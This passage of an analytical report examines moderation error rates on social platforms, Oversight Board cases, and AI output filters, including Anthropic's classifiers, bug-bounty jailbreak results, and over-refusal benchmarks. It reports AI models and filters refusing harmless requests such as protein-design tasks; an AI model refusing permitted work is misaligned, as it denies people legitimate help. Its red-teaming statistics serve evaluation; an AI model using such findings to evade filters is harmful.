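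Chatbot users have even less reason to complain than social media users, because rewording a question and trying again is usually quicker than reporting a wrong block. Anthropic could divide confirmed user reports of wrong blocks by all blocks to get a lower bound on the share of blocks that are wrong, but this bound would probably be looser than a social media platform's.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. A user may explain on appeal that a post quoted a slur in order to condemn it, which the text alone did not show. The removal wronged the user, but a better classifier with the same information might also have removed the post. Sellers on SHEIN and Amazon may win appeals so often because they fix a listing or send in a missing document, although Maynard suggests only that products tend to be reinstated after a second review. Partial reversals are also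 ambiguous, since a platform that shortens a suspension may still believe that the user broke the rules.

Rejected appeals don't prove that the original decisions were accurate either. The company that made the decision also reviews it, using the same rules and often the same staff guidance. If reviewers share a misunderstanding with the people who labeled the training data, they will uphold the classifier's mistakes, so checking for this requires someone outside the company.

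### Review by Appeals Centre Europe

Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a dispute to a certified body independent of the platform, but few do. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body based in Dublin, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest and Threads. It described the certified bodies as Europe's "best-kept secret", according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*.

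The procedure is free for users. The Appeals Centre checks that a dispute is within its scope, asks the platform for the content, and decides whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions it makes for human rights. In December 2025, for instance, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Appeals Centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

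Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*, and about 12,400 were eligible. After reviewing the content, the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193. In another 7,378 cases, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content.

The Appeals Centre overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the cases it reviewed. Counting defaults as losses for the platform raises the figure to 88%, but a default is evidence of how the platform cooperated, not of whether the post broke the rules. If the Appeals Centre had been able to review all 10,285 cases, its reversal rate could have been anywhere from 17% to 88%.

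| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed | Platform overturned | Defaults among all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed content | nearly 600 | 52% | about two-thirds |
| Content left up | about 2,160 | 63% | about a third |
| Suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% | nearly all |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 72% |

The defaults are spread unevenly because the Appeals Centre can open the user's link to a post that is still online, even if the platform doesn't send the post. Once a platform has removed a post or suspended an account, usually only the platform can supply the evidence. As a result, three-quarters of the reviewed cases concern content left up, and the 59% mostly describes those cases.

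Suspensions are the most common kind of dispute and the least documented. More than 5,000 eligible users asked for a review of a suspension. The Appeals Centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but they sometimes say they can't find it, or send something else, such as the text of the user's profile. They also sometimes argue that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules. The 35% reversal rate is therefore based on a few percent of the eligible cases. Platforms may have supplied evidence mainly where they expected to win, which would make the rate too low, or mainly where their records were in order.

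YouTube said in October 2025 that the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. The two later reached an agreement, and YouTube has since sent the Centre its first pieces of content.

Reviews also need to be separated from defaults in other figures for out-of-court disputes. Maynard found that the bodies decided 85.5% of 7,770 cases against the platforms in the second half of 2025, and wondered whether stronger cases reach this stage or platforms judge their own decisions too leniently. Defaults probably explain much of this rate, since it is close to the Appeals Centre's 88%. Defaults also raise the rate at User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, but by a smaller amount. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, put its share of unjustified platform decisions at 84.4% of all concluded cases but 72.1% of those that received a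 substantive legal review. Two of the five authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that its reviews are needed. The European Commission gave a much lower figure, 52% of closed cases in the first half of 2025, but didn't explain how it treated defaults.

Outside bodies see so few disputes that dividing their reversals by all removals gives a number close to zero, so even the cases they review can't supply a lower bound like the one from internal appeals. The cases can still test the platforms' judgment on contested posts, where an independent reader of the same rules disagreed with the removal about half the time. When someone contests a removal outside the company, the platform's decision is therefore weak evidence that the post broke the rules. Some of these disagreements will be close calls on vague rules. The outside decisions are not binding, and platforms don't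 always accept that they were wrong. Eder and colleagues report that content disputed at User Rights ended up as the body had recommended in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but only around 13% at Meta.

### Disputes over content left up

Almost all appeal data concerns false positives, because people who lose a post know about it and want it back. Appeals occasionally provide evidence of false negatives, when someone reports a post, the platform keeps it up, and that person objects.

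In the first half of 2025, people in the EU contested 1.94 million Facebook decisions to leave organic content up, and Meta removed the content in 190,252 cases, or 9.8%. On Tumblr, Automattic approved one appeal from a person who had reported content, rejected eight such appeals and classed 144 other submissions as invalid because they were new reports.

The Appeals Centre overturned 55% of Facebook's decisions to leave content up, more than five times Meta's own reversal rate. A stricter reading of the rules may explain part of the gap, but the Appeals Centre also receives very different cases from Meta. Many people report posts to Meta that merely annoy them, and they can object to its answer with little effort. The Appeals Centre's cases come disproportionately from organizations that know the rules and collect examples.

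Three such organizations submitted nearly half of the reviewed disputes over content left up. digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and the Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium all campaign against hate speech, and the Appeals Centre agreed with them in 68% of their disputes. Without these disputes, its reversal rate for content left up would be about 58%. In March 2026, another non-profit, Vigilia Tech, also sent hundreds of disputes, about racist comments on Instagram around a football match. The Appeals Centre overturned Meta's decision in all 20 it had reviewed.

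This kind of searching is close to what measuring recall requires, but the campaigners look where they expect to find violations and submit the clearest ones. Their success rate therefore measures how well they choose cases, not what share of hateful posts the platforms miss. Even a lower bound on the miss rate would require knowing the total number of violating posts. The disputes do show that platforms miss many violations of certain kinds. digiQ won 84% of its reviewed cases, most of them about hate speech in Slovak that automated filtering had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. A filter could have respectable average recall and still perform badly in a small language like Slovak.

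Even this evidence isn't available for model filters. A campaign group can browse public posts but can't read other people's chatbot conversations, so outsiders have to write harmful prompts themselves to find what the filters miss.

Comparing the reversal rates for removals and for decisions to leave content up within one policy area hints at whether platforms remove too much or too little. On restricted goods and services, such as drugs and weapons, the Appeals Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of 19 decisions to leave content up, which suggests that platforms remove too much under this policy. On hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave content up. Platforms may be too lenient there, or the campaign groups may have picked stronger cases than the users who wanted their own posts back.

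## Oversight Board rulings on automated enforcement

Appeal records show how often a platform reversed its decisions, but rarely why those decisions were wrong. The Oversight Board can often find out why, because it questions Meta about the decisions it reviews, and it publishes most of the answers. Three of its cases about automated removals and one about a disabled account show in detail how a filter, or the penalties attached to it, can fail.

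### How the Board chooses cases

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can submit a case to the Oversight Board. Meta can also refer decisions it considers "significant and difficult", though the Board may decline them, according to Facebook's *Oversight Board to Start Hearing Cases* (2020). The Oversight Board (2020) had received more than 20,000 submissions when it announced its first six cases. It prioritized cases that could affect many users, mattered greatly to public debate or raised important questions about Facebook's policies. The criteria the Oversight Board (2024) later published also call for cases from a range of regions and languages.

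Cases chosen this way can't show how often Meta errs, because the Board looks for hard and consequential decisions. Its overturn rate also depends on the type of decision. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, standard decisions are in-depth reviews with recommendations, expedited decisions deal with urgent situations, and summary decisions cover cases in which Meta reversed its original decision after the Board selected the case. Because of this definition, nearly all summary decisions involve an error by Meta.

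In all three of the removal cases below, Meta restored the post after the Board picked the case. In the earliest case, Meta (then called Facebook) argued that this left nothing to decide. It also asked the Board to judge the outcome, not whether software or a person had produced it. The Board refused in its decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. If it had agreed, Meta could have ended any inquiry into its software by conceding the mistake.

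A single case can show that a type of failure happens and at which step the safeguards failed. This evidence applies to model filters better than an error rate does, because it depends on how a system works rather than on what people post.

### One error copied many times

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that resembled the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. The post had been viewed three times by January 2022, when Meta's software matched the cartoon with an image in a Media Matching Service bank for criminal organizations and removed it.

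According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a human reviewer had added the image to the bank by mistake, even though Meta required two reviewers to agree before adding an image to a bank of this kind. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, the one on inciting violence. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

The software used the same entry to remove every identical copy it found. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 (98%) won. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the bank entry alone, so the software could keep removing other copies. The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time this user's post was removed, but the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then reversed the remaining removals, along with the resulting strikes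 (penalty points against an account) and feature limits.

Meta told the Board how many posts it had removed but did not let the Board publish the number, saying it didn't accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. Appeal rates allow a rough guess. If users contested these removals as often as Facebook's EU users contested removals of organic content in early 2025, Meta removed about 2,300 copies. If they appealed at the higher rate estimated earlier for wrongful removals, the number was closer to 600. The number could also be much larger, since the software was scanning old posts and their authors may never have noticed the removals.

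Output filters have less use for this kind of matching, because a model seldom writes the same answer twice. But the model's input does repeat. A business that builds a customer service tool on Claude may send the same instructions with every request, and Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads. If a classifier flagged one sentence in those instructions as dangerous, the filter could block the tool for all of its users. The business would probably notice within hours, but a person with the same sentence in a chatbot's stored memory might only conclude that the chatbot had become unhelpful. Meta had 210 successful appeals to alert it, whereas an AI company would have to search for clusters of similar flags itself.

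The Board asked Meta to recheck banked items that lose many appeals, to set time limits for removing wrong entries, and to publish error rates for the banks by policy. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta agreed to the first request in part. It expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement on a cluster of content after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of the total. Meta said that some established banks remove items with high appeal rates within 48 hours, but it wouldn't set one limit for all banks. It declined to publish the error rates, which it thought would confuse people without more context.

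The circuit breaker is probably the most valuable of these changes. In the cartoon case, Meta's alert worked, but nobody acted on it. An automatic pause stops the damage without waiting for someone to read the alert.

### An exception the classifier does not know

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a pink picture on Instagram for a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with uncovered nipples, and a title in Portuguese that included the words "Breast Cancer". A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post. Facebook's rules explicitly allowed nipples for breast cancer awareness, but the software didn't recognize the words showing that the exception applied.

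Meta also told the user that the post broke Instagram's own guidelines, which did not mention this exception. Meta learned of the error only through the Board and restored the post in early December, after the campaign month had ended. The Oversight Board recommended better detection of text in images and a right to human review of appeals in nudity cases. It also asked Meta to continuously check a statistically representative sample of its automated removals. Such a sample would include mistakes that nobody appealed.

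Meta improved the text detection in July 2021. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, over 30 days in February and March 2023 the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. Meta reported 1,000 such posts for the 28 days from March 21. The daily effect was less than half as large in the second period, so scaling either figure to a yearly total would be unreliable. The figures do not show how many of these posts the reviewers left up, or how many similar posts the software still removed.

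Some of the errors persisted. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers 15 posts by users in 11 countries that Meta wrongly removed in the autumn of 2024, more than three years after the fix, and then restored. Six contained illustrations of symptoms, similar to the original case. Others showed mastectomy scars with nipple tattoos, or photographs with captions about a person's experience of the disease. The Board found that Meta had never really addressed the proposed audit. Meta had also declined to guarantee human review, on the grounds that people already handle most appeals against nudity removals except when there are too few reviewers. The 15 posts can't show whether the classifier had become better or worse since 2021, which the audit that Meta didn't adopt could have measured.

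A model filter is at least as vulnerable to this failure. The same question about how a virus spreads between cells may come from a student, a vaccine researcher or someone with bad intentions. The picture in the Brazilian post showed that the exception applied, so better software could detect it. In a chat, the exception often depends on who is asking and why, which the filter can't verify even if the user explains. So better language understanding will correct fewer of these errors in a model filter than it did on Instagram, and correcting some of them may require proof of identity or profession.

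### A threshold changed without notice

After the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023, and the start of Israel's military campaign in Gaza, violent and graphic posts surged on Meta's platforms. In response, Meta lowered the confidence thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza in the classifiers that enforce its policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment. As of December 11, Meta had not restored the earlier settings.

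In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a classifier removed the video as too graphic, and software rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score. No person reviewed the post at either stage. Meta later said it couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited. It added that even if the video did, it should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness. The Board noted that Meta's software did not appear to be set up to choose a warning screen in such cases.

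The Board concluded only that the lower threshold "may have" contributed to the error. The link is uncertain because Meta rejected the appeal on the grounds that its classifiers had "a high confidence level" in the violation, and a score that high might have led to removal under the old threshold too. In its 2024 paper on automation, the Board made the stronger claim that the change led to "drastic removal" of permitted content, but it gave no figures.

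A company that measures only precision can also mistake a lower threshold for an improvement. On the invented platform from the first table, 1,000 of 100,000 posts were violations and precision was 75%. If a war raised the number of violations to 5,000 and the company lowered the threshold, recall might rise from 60% to 80% and the false positive rate from 0.2% to 1%. The filter would then remove 4,000 violating posts and 950 permitted ones. Precision would rise to 81%, although a permitted post would be five times as likely to be removed as before.

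Meta softened the consequences by withholding strikes for posts that its matching banks removed automatically, and it announced this publicly. The Board's decision mentions no similar announcement about the thresholds. People whose posts Meta removed could not have known that the same posts might have stayed up in September.

An AI company can change the threshold of an output filter just as easily, and for all users at once. Anthropic was open about its deliberately broad blocking around Claude Fable 5, but a company could make such a change without announcing it. Outsiders would have a better chance of detecting it than on Instagram, because they could send the same harmless prompts every day and record how many the filter blocks. On Instagram, they would have to keep posting borderline videos, which would put their accounts at risk. The daily prompts would show that something had changed,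 but not whether the company had moved the threshold, retrained the classifier or altered the model's own refusals.

### A penalty the user cannot understand

In the fourth case, unlike the others, people made the enforcement decision and Meta won. In 2025, Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) states that Meta referred the case and that the Board selected it on January 20, 2026. The Oversight Board's June 4 ruling, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), upheld the ban.

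Meta did not act on either threat when it appeared, and reviewed them only because the journalist knew people who worked at the company. In its first review, Meta removed a different post, which had insulted the journalist, and it identified the threats only after a second complaint. The Board noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

The ban was easy to justify, but the rules behind it were hard to follow. Meta can permanently ban an account for one extremely serious violation or for accumulated strikes, and users had to consult several pages to learn this. One page set the threshold for a 30-day restriction on creating content at five strikes, and another set it at ten. This account had received ten restrictions, seven of them for 30 days, but they only stopped it from broadcasting live. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules,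 so a user can go straight from a restriction that many people would never notice to a permanent ban.

The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case. Many came from other users who said that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation although they had never posted anything of the kind, or that it had rejected their appeals within moments. These commenters selected themselves, and the Board could not check their stories, so the comments can't show how many bans are wrong. They do show that many users didn't know what they had supposedly done. The Board advised that an appeal is not effective if it sends the same case through the same automated process. Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations.

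Wrong flags from an output filter could also lead to bans, since OpenAI reviews accounts that reach a risk threshold and can suspend them. The average false positive rate is a poor predictor of wrongful bans because some people are wrongly flagged much more often than others. In an invented example, a company reviews any account with five flags in a month. A person who sends 1,000 ordinary messages, each with a 0.1% chance of a wrong flag, has about a 0.4% chance of reaching five. A virologist who sends only 100 messages, each with a 5% chance of a wrong flag, has a better than 50% chance.

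AI companies would also find it harder to explain their decisions. Meta can show a user the post that broke the rules and can usually name the rule without much danger. Explaining exactly why a conversation about pathogens triggered a filter could help the next person get around it. AI companies therefore have a better reason than Meta to send vague notices, and their users are more likely to receive them. A banned chatbot user loses a useful tool and perhaps stored conversations, but usually not an audience or contact with friends.

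### How far Meta has followed the recommendations

The published success rates for the Oversight Board's recommendations are generous. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 317 recommendations since 2021 and classed 74% as implemented, in progress or described by Meta as something it already did. In December 2025, the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* stated that Meta had "implemented 75%" of more than 300. This figure probably uses the same broad definition, since it is so close to the first. Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), published by Meta, states that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, though responses can include refusals.

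A more detailed list from Meta covers the second half of 2025. Of its 89 entries, 21 are complete, 49 are in progress, 17 are long-term work, and Meta will give no further updates on the other two. Entries marked complete can fall short of what the Board asked for. For example, the Board recommended that Meta's new research library adequately replace CrowdTangle, an older tool for studying posts. It would have considered this done when a survey found that at least 75% of researchers could continue their work. Meta marked the item as complete and implemented in part, without citing a survey.

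Most of the measured effects are counts of how many people used a new feature. After the Board asked Meta to let users explain their posts on appeal, Meta received more than seven million appeals over hate speech removals in February 2024, and 80% of the users added context. One in three of those said the post was a joke. It is unknown whether reviewers then made better decisions. Since early 2025, users who commit a first, less serious violation can complete a short lesson instead of receiving a strike. In three months, nearly three million people started the lesson and more than 80% finished, so about 2.4 million avoided a strike. The lesson makes false positives less harmful to users but does not make them less likely.

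Meta used to remove posts that placed the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", near the name of a person or group on its list of dangerous organizations, and this word caused more removals than any other. After Meta adopted most of the Board's advice to relax the rule, the Board's own data team found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word rose by 19.5%. This is good evidence that Meta permitted more speech, although events in the news may explain part of the rise.

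Meta has disclosed the least about the classifiers themselves. The Board asked Meta to explain publicly how confident a classifier must be before it removes a post without human review, and reported in December 2025 that Meta had not fully done so. The Board didn't press Meta further in its Al-Shifa decision. PBS's *Meta’s oversight board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos of* reported that Meta announced it would provide no further updates on the case because the Board had made no new recommendations.

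### Criticisms of the Board and its replies

Critics have pointed to the Oversight Board's small number of cases from the start. Axios' *More than 20,000 users submit cases to Facebook oversight board* (2020) took the first six as a sign of the limits of human oversight on a platform of Facebook's size. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Board acknowledges the small number but replies that the cases it chooses raise problems shared by many users. The cartoon case supports this, since one inquiry led Meta to restore all the other copies and rethink its banks. The breast cancer case supports it less well, because similar posts were still being removed four years later.

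The Board's rulings are slow, a problem it has only partly fixed. It published the cartoon decision eight months after the removal and the account ruling four and a half months after taking the case. Expedited cases take at most 30 days, but they leave less time for research and outside comments. Meta usually restores the post much sooner, when it learns that the Board is interested. The owner of a filter may retrain it every few weeks, so a ruling after eight months could describe a version that has since been replaced.

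Meta also funds the Board. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added an undisclosed amount to secure operations through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The Board says the money sits in an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take back what it has committed if it dislikes a ruling. This protects the Board, but Meta still decides whether to pay again when the money runs out. The Board also depends on Meta for information, and the secret number of cartoon removals is probably the clearest example of how that limits it.

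Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it can decline policy recommendations as long as it responds publicly within 60 days. The Board argues that even a rejected recommendation can bring facts into the open and lead to changes later, though it also admits to frustrations. No other platform has adopted the Board's model. When Meta announced in January 2025 that its software would stop scanning for less severe violations, it cited "too many mistakes" but published no error rates, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). The Board responded in April with 17 recommendations.

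## Controlled tests of model output filters

Someone testing a model filter can choose the inputs, decide beforehand which are harmless, and send the same ones to several filters or to one filter every week, whereas platform records only cover errors on what people happened to post. A company can also run a new filter on real traffic before letting it block anything. Anthropic has published results for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from both real traffic and tests by paid attackers.

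### A cheap check before an expensive one

Constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed, which Anthropic uses to generate artificial training examples. The 2025 version had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a single classifier that reads the prompt and answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. This roughly halved the rate of serious failures under attack but increased the filter's computation by 50%. To reduce the computation, the paper split the filtering into two stages.

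The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's activations into a score. The model has already computed these activations to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. It updates its score with every word fragment and averages over recent ones, so a single odd word is unlikely to set off an alarm. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores,

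final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score,

and refuses only if the result is too high.

In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. About 109 of every 110 exchanges sent to the second stage were therefore allowed. The probe alone, at the same threshold, would have refused one exchange in 18. With the second stage, most of its false alarms only use some extra computing time. According to Anthropic, the full system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

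Scientists may benefit less than other users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The probe also supplies 55% of the final score, so some of these false positives could remain after the second stage.

### The flag rate on real traffic

The trial was a shadow deployment, in which a filter runs on live traffic and the company records what the filter would have blocked. It covered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 2025 system's rate of 0.38%.

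The design itself probably accounts for much less than that. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it flagged 0.073% of production traffic, and 0.05% is only about a third lower. A flag rate also depends on where the company sets the threshold. The researchers set both the rebuilt older design and the single combined classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At those same settings, the older design flagged about twice as much production traffic as the combined classifier, 0.073% compared with 0.038%.

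Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those queries presumably came from people who did want help with a weapon. If *F* is the flag rate, *b* the base rate and *r* recall, then

false positive rate = (*F* − *rb*) / (1 − *b*).

The false positive rate can't exceed *F*, here 0.05%, as long as the filter flags harmful exchanges at a higher rate than exchanges overall. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the filter caught 80% of those, the false positive rate would be 0.042% and only 16% of flags would be correct. If no exchange were harmful, every flag would be wrong. Only a review of the flagged exchanges could show what share of the flags were correct.

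The bound is also only an average across all traffic. If toxicologists sent 0.1% of the traffic, the filter could block half of their exchanges without the overall rate exceeding 0.05%. Shadow deployment does not measure how people respond to a block. Users saw no refusals from the new filter during the trial, so nobody reworded a question in response and triggered the filter again.

Even so, the figure is close to the shares of content that Meta (at most about 0.03%) and TikTok (at least 0.02%) remove by mistake. The similarity offers limited reassurance because Meta and TikTok enforce long lists of rules, while this filter covers one group of weapons. A company that adds filters for cybersecurity or other subjects will block more in total.

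### Failures under attack

To look for misses, Anthropic offered bounties to people who could defeat the filter. They looked for a single method that would get the model to answer eight forbidden questions in detail. Cunningham and colleagues counted it as a serious failure when one method worked on more than five of the questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

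| Design | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Single combined classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The final system had one serious failure in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts to defeat it, and no method worked on all eight questions. But the counts are small. At the older design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final system is probably harder to defeat than the older one, but this comparison is only moderate evidence of that. The result also depends on who is trying. Nobody in the bounty program found a method that worked on every question against the two-stage design without a probe, but outside experts did, using automated tools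 and a lot of effort.

One failure in 198,000 attempts does not mean that the filter has a recall of 99.9995%. Many attempts were presumably half-finished experiments, or requests that the model would have refused without the filter. A method that extracted full answers to three of the eight questions would not count as a failure. The testers were also unusual because they were paid to keep changing their approach until something worked. An ordinary user may make a harmful request directly, which should be easier to catch, or ask about something vaguer than the eight test questions, which could be harder.

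Cunningham and colleagues also measured something closer to recall. They ran their filters on about 7,000 saved exchanges from attackers whose work they had never used for training. The best probe, used alone, let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. Like the EU recall figures, this miss rate applies only to items the company chose.

### Benchmarks of harmless prompts

A benchmark can measure false positives directly because its prompts are already labeled as harmless. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, and OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts in 2024. The best models now refuse few XSTest prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models in August 2026 on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest prompts, and between 6.2%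 and 32.8% of prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a more difficult subset of OR-Bench.

Jordan counted blocks by the provider's filter separately from the model's own refusals. For Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, the filter blocked 17.4% of prompts and the model refused another 6.2%, so the filter caused almost three-quarters of the wrong refusals. Most benchmarks would have reported only the combined number, which readers could have attributed entirely to the model's training.

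Across all test sets, the filter on Opus 5 blocked 517 of 5,914 prompts labeled harmless, or 8.7%. That is about 170 times the flag rate in Anthropic's shadow deployment. The filters differ, but much of the gap must come from the test prompts, which people wrote or selected because they look dangerous. The 8.7% rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often Opus 5 blocks ordinary questions.

The filter also blocked 16.3% of the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, slightly less than the share it blocked of the supposedly harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. The filter is meant to catch only some kinds of harm, so it probably let through many harmful prompts on subjects outside its scope and blocked harmless ones on subjects within it. Some of the wrong blocks may result from Anthropic's deliberate safety margin.

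*PGuard* (2026) describes a filter for models that handle both text and images. Versions of the filter wrongly blocked 6% to 15% of prompts in the XSTest and OR-Bench benchmarks, but only 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries in real traffic and at most 0.6% of harmless traffic that included images. Error rates were lower in real traffic than on the benchmarks, but a filter that blocks one harmless text query in 20 would still be unusable in most products.

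The most detailed benchmark from 2026 covers biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the protein. The harmless version might ask for a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein, while the "dual-use" version names a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. It also has 15 control prompts that openly ask for something harmful. The table shows how often seven of the 19 models refused.

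| Model | Harmless | Dual-use | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Models that refuse more harmful prompts usually refuse more harmless ones too. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a broader safety benchmark, found a rank correlation of 0.84 between the two. The trade-off isn't fixed, since Grok 4.20 refused every openly harmful prompt and very few harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless prompts more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, which already refused every prompt in the other two columns. Opus 4.7 may be better at catching disguised requests, which this benchmark doesn't contain.

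These rates count both blocks by filters and refusals by the models themselves. Anthropic's refusals of the openly harmful prompts were all returned as filtered content, and 99.8% of its refusals in the main test cited safety policy, so a filter may have made many of those decisions too. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so refusing them isn't clearly correct. All five researchers work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and had run into such refusals themselves.

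### Different verdicts on the same text

Many developers use guard models, which are classifiers that label a prompt or answer as safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them and found very different balances between wrong flags and misses. PolyGuard-8B did well on both when judging prompts, wrongly flagging 9.1% of safe ones and missing 9.6% of unsafe ones. Those rates would still be far too high for ordinary chatbot traffic, because if one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, only about one in 1,000 of the model's flags would be correct.

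In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues gave three guard models the same 308,308 sentences from the web. They measured agreement between the models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60, but Meta's Llama Guard had only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard.

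Different rules explain part of this. Among sentences that had passed four older filters for training data, 69% of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's flags were for toxicity or how groups are represented. A developer who switches guard models therefore also changes the rules, perhaps unintentionally.

Testing language models as social media moderators allows a more direct comparison with platforms. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 3,306 posts from Bluesky, a platform similar to X. It compared the models' decisions with those of Bluesky's moderators and two of the researchers, and reported sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of permitted posts left alone).

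On posts where all three human judgments agreed, the models' sensitivity for rudeness was 95% to 98% and their specificity was 91% to 96%. For intolerance and threats, specificity was 98% to 100%, but most models missed substantially more violations. These results overstate the models' accuracy because the researchers left out posts on which people disagreed. On rudeness, pairs of human judges agreed on only 83% to 92% of posts.

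Violations are also much rarer on Bluesky than in the test. In a sample of 4.3 million posts, the moderators had applied the three labels only 261 times. A model with 99% specificity would flag about 43,000 posts that the moderators had not labeled. The moderators surely overlooked many violations, so some of these flags would be correct, but probably not enough to make automatic removal acceptable.

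A filter's decisions can also change over time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that regularly asks models to repeat Wikipedia passages about 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more content about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 started refusing passages about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. The passages stayed the same, so something in OpenAI's system must have changed. Dai and colleagues point to political events at the time but can't establish a cause.

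### Errors by language, identity and topic

Model filters' error rates vary by language, as Meta's reversals of automated removals do. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested five automated filters on hateful text without obvious slurs and on harmless text that resembles hate speech. In every language, each filter either flagged at least 20% of the harmless cases or missed at least 20% of the hateful ones. A list of banned words flagged 53% of the harmless cases in English but only 4% in Arabic. The Arabic list missed every hateful case, so its low false positive rate is misleading on its own.

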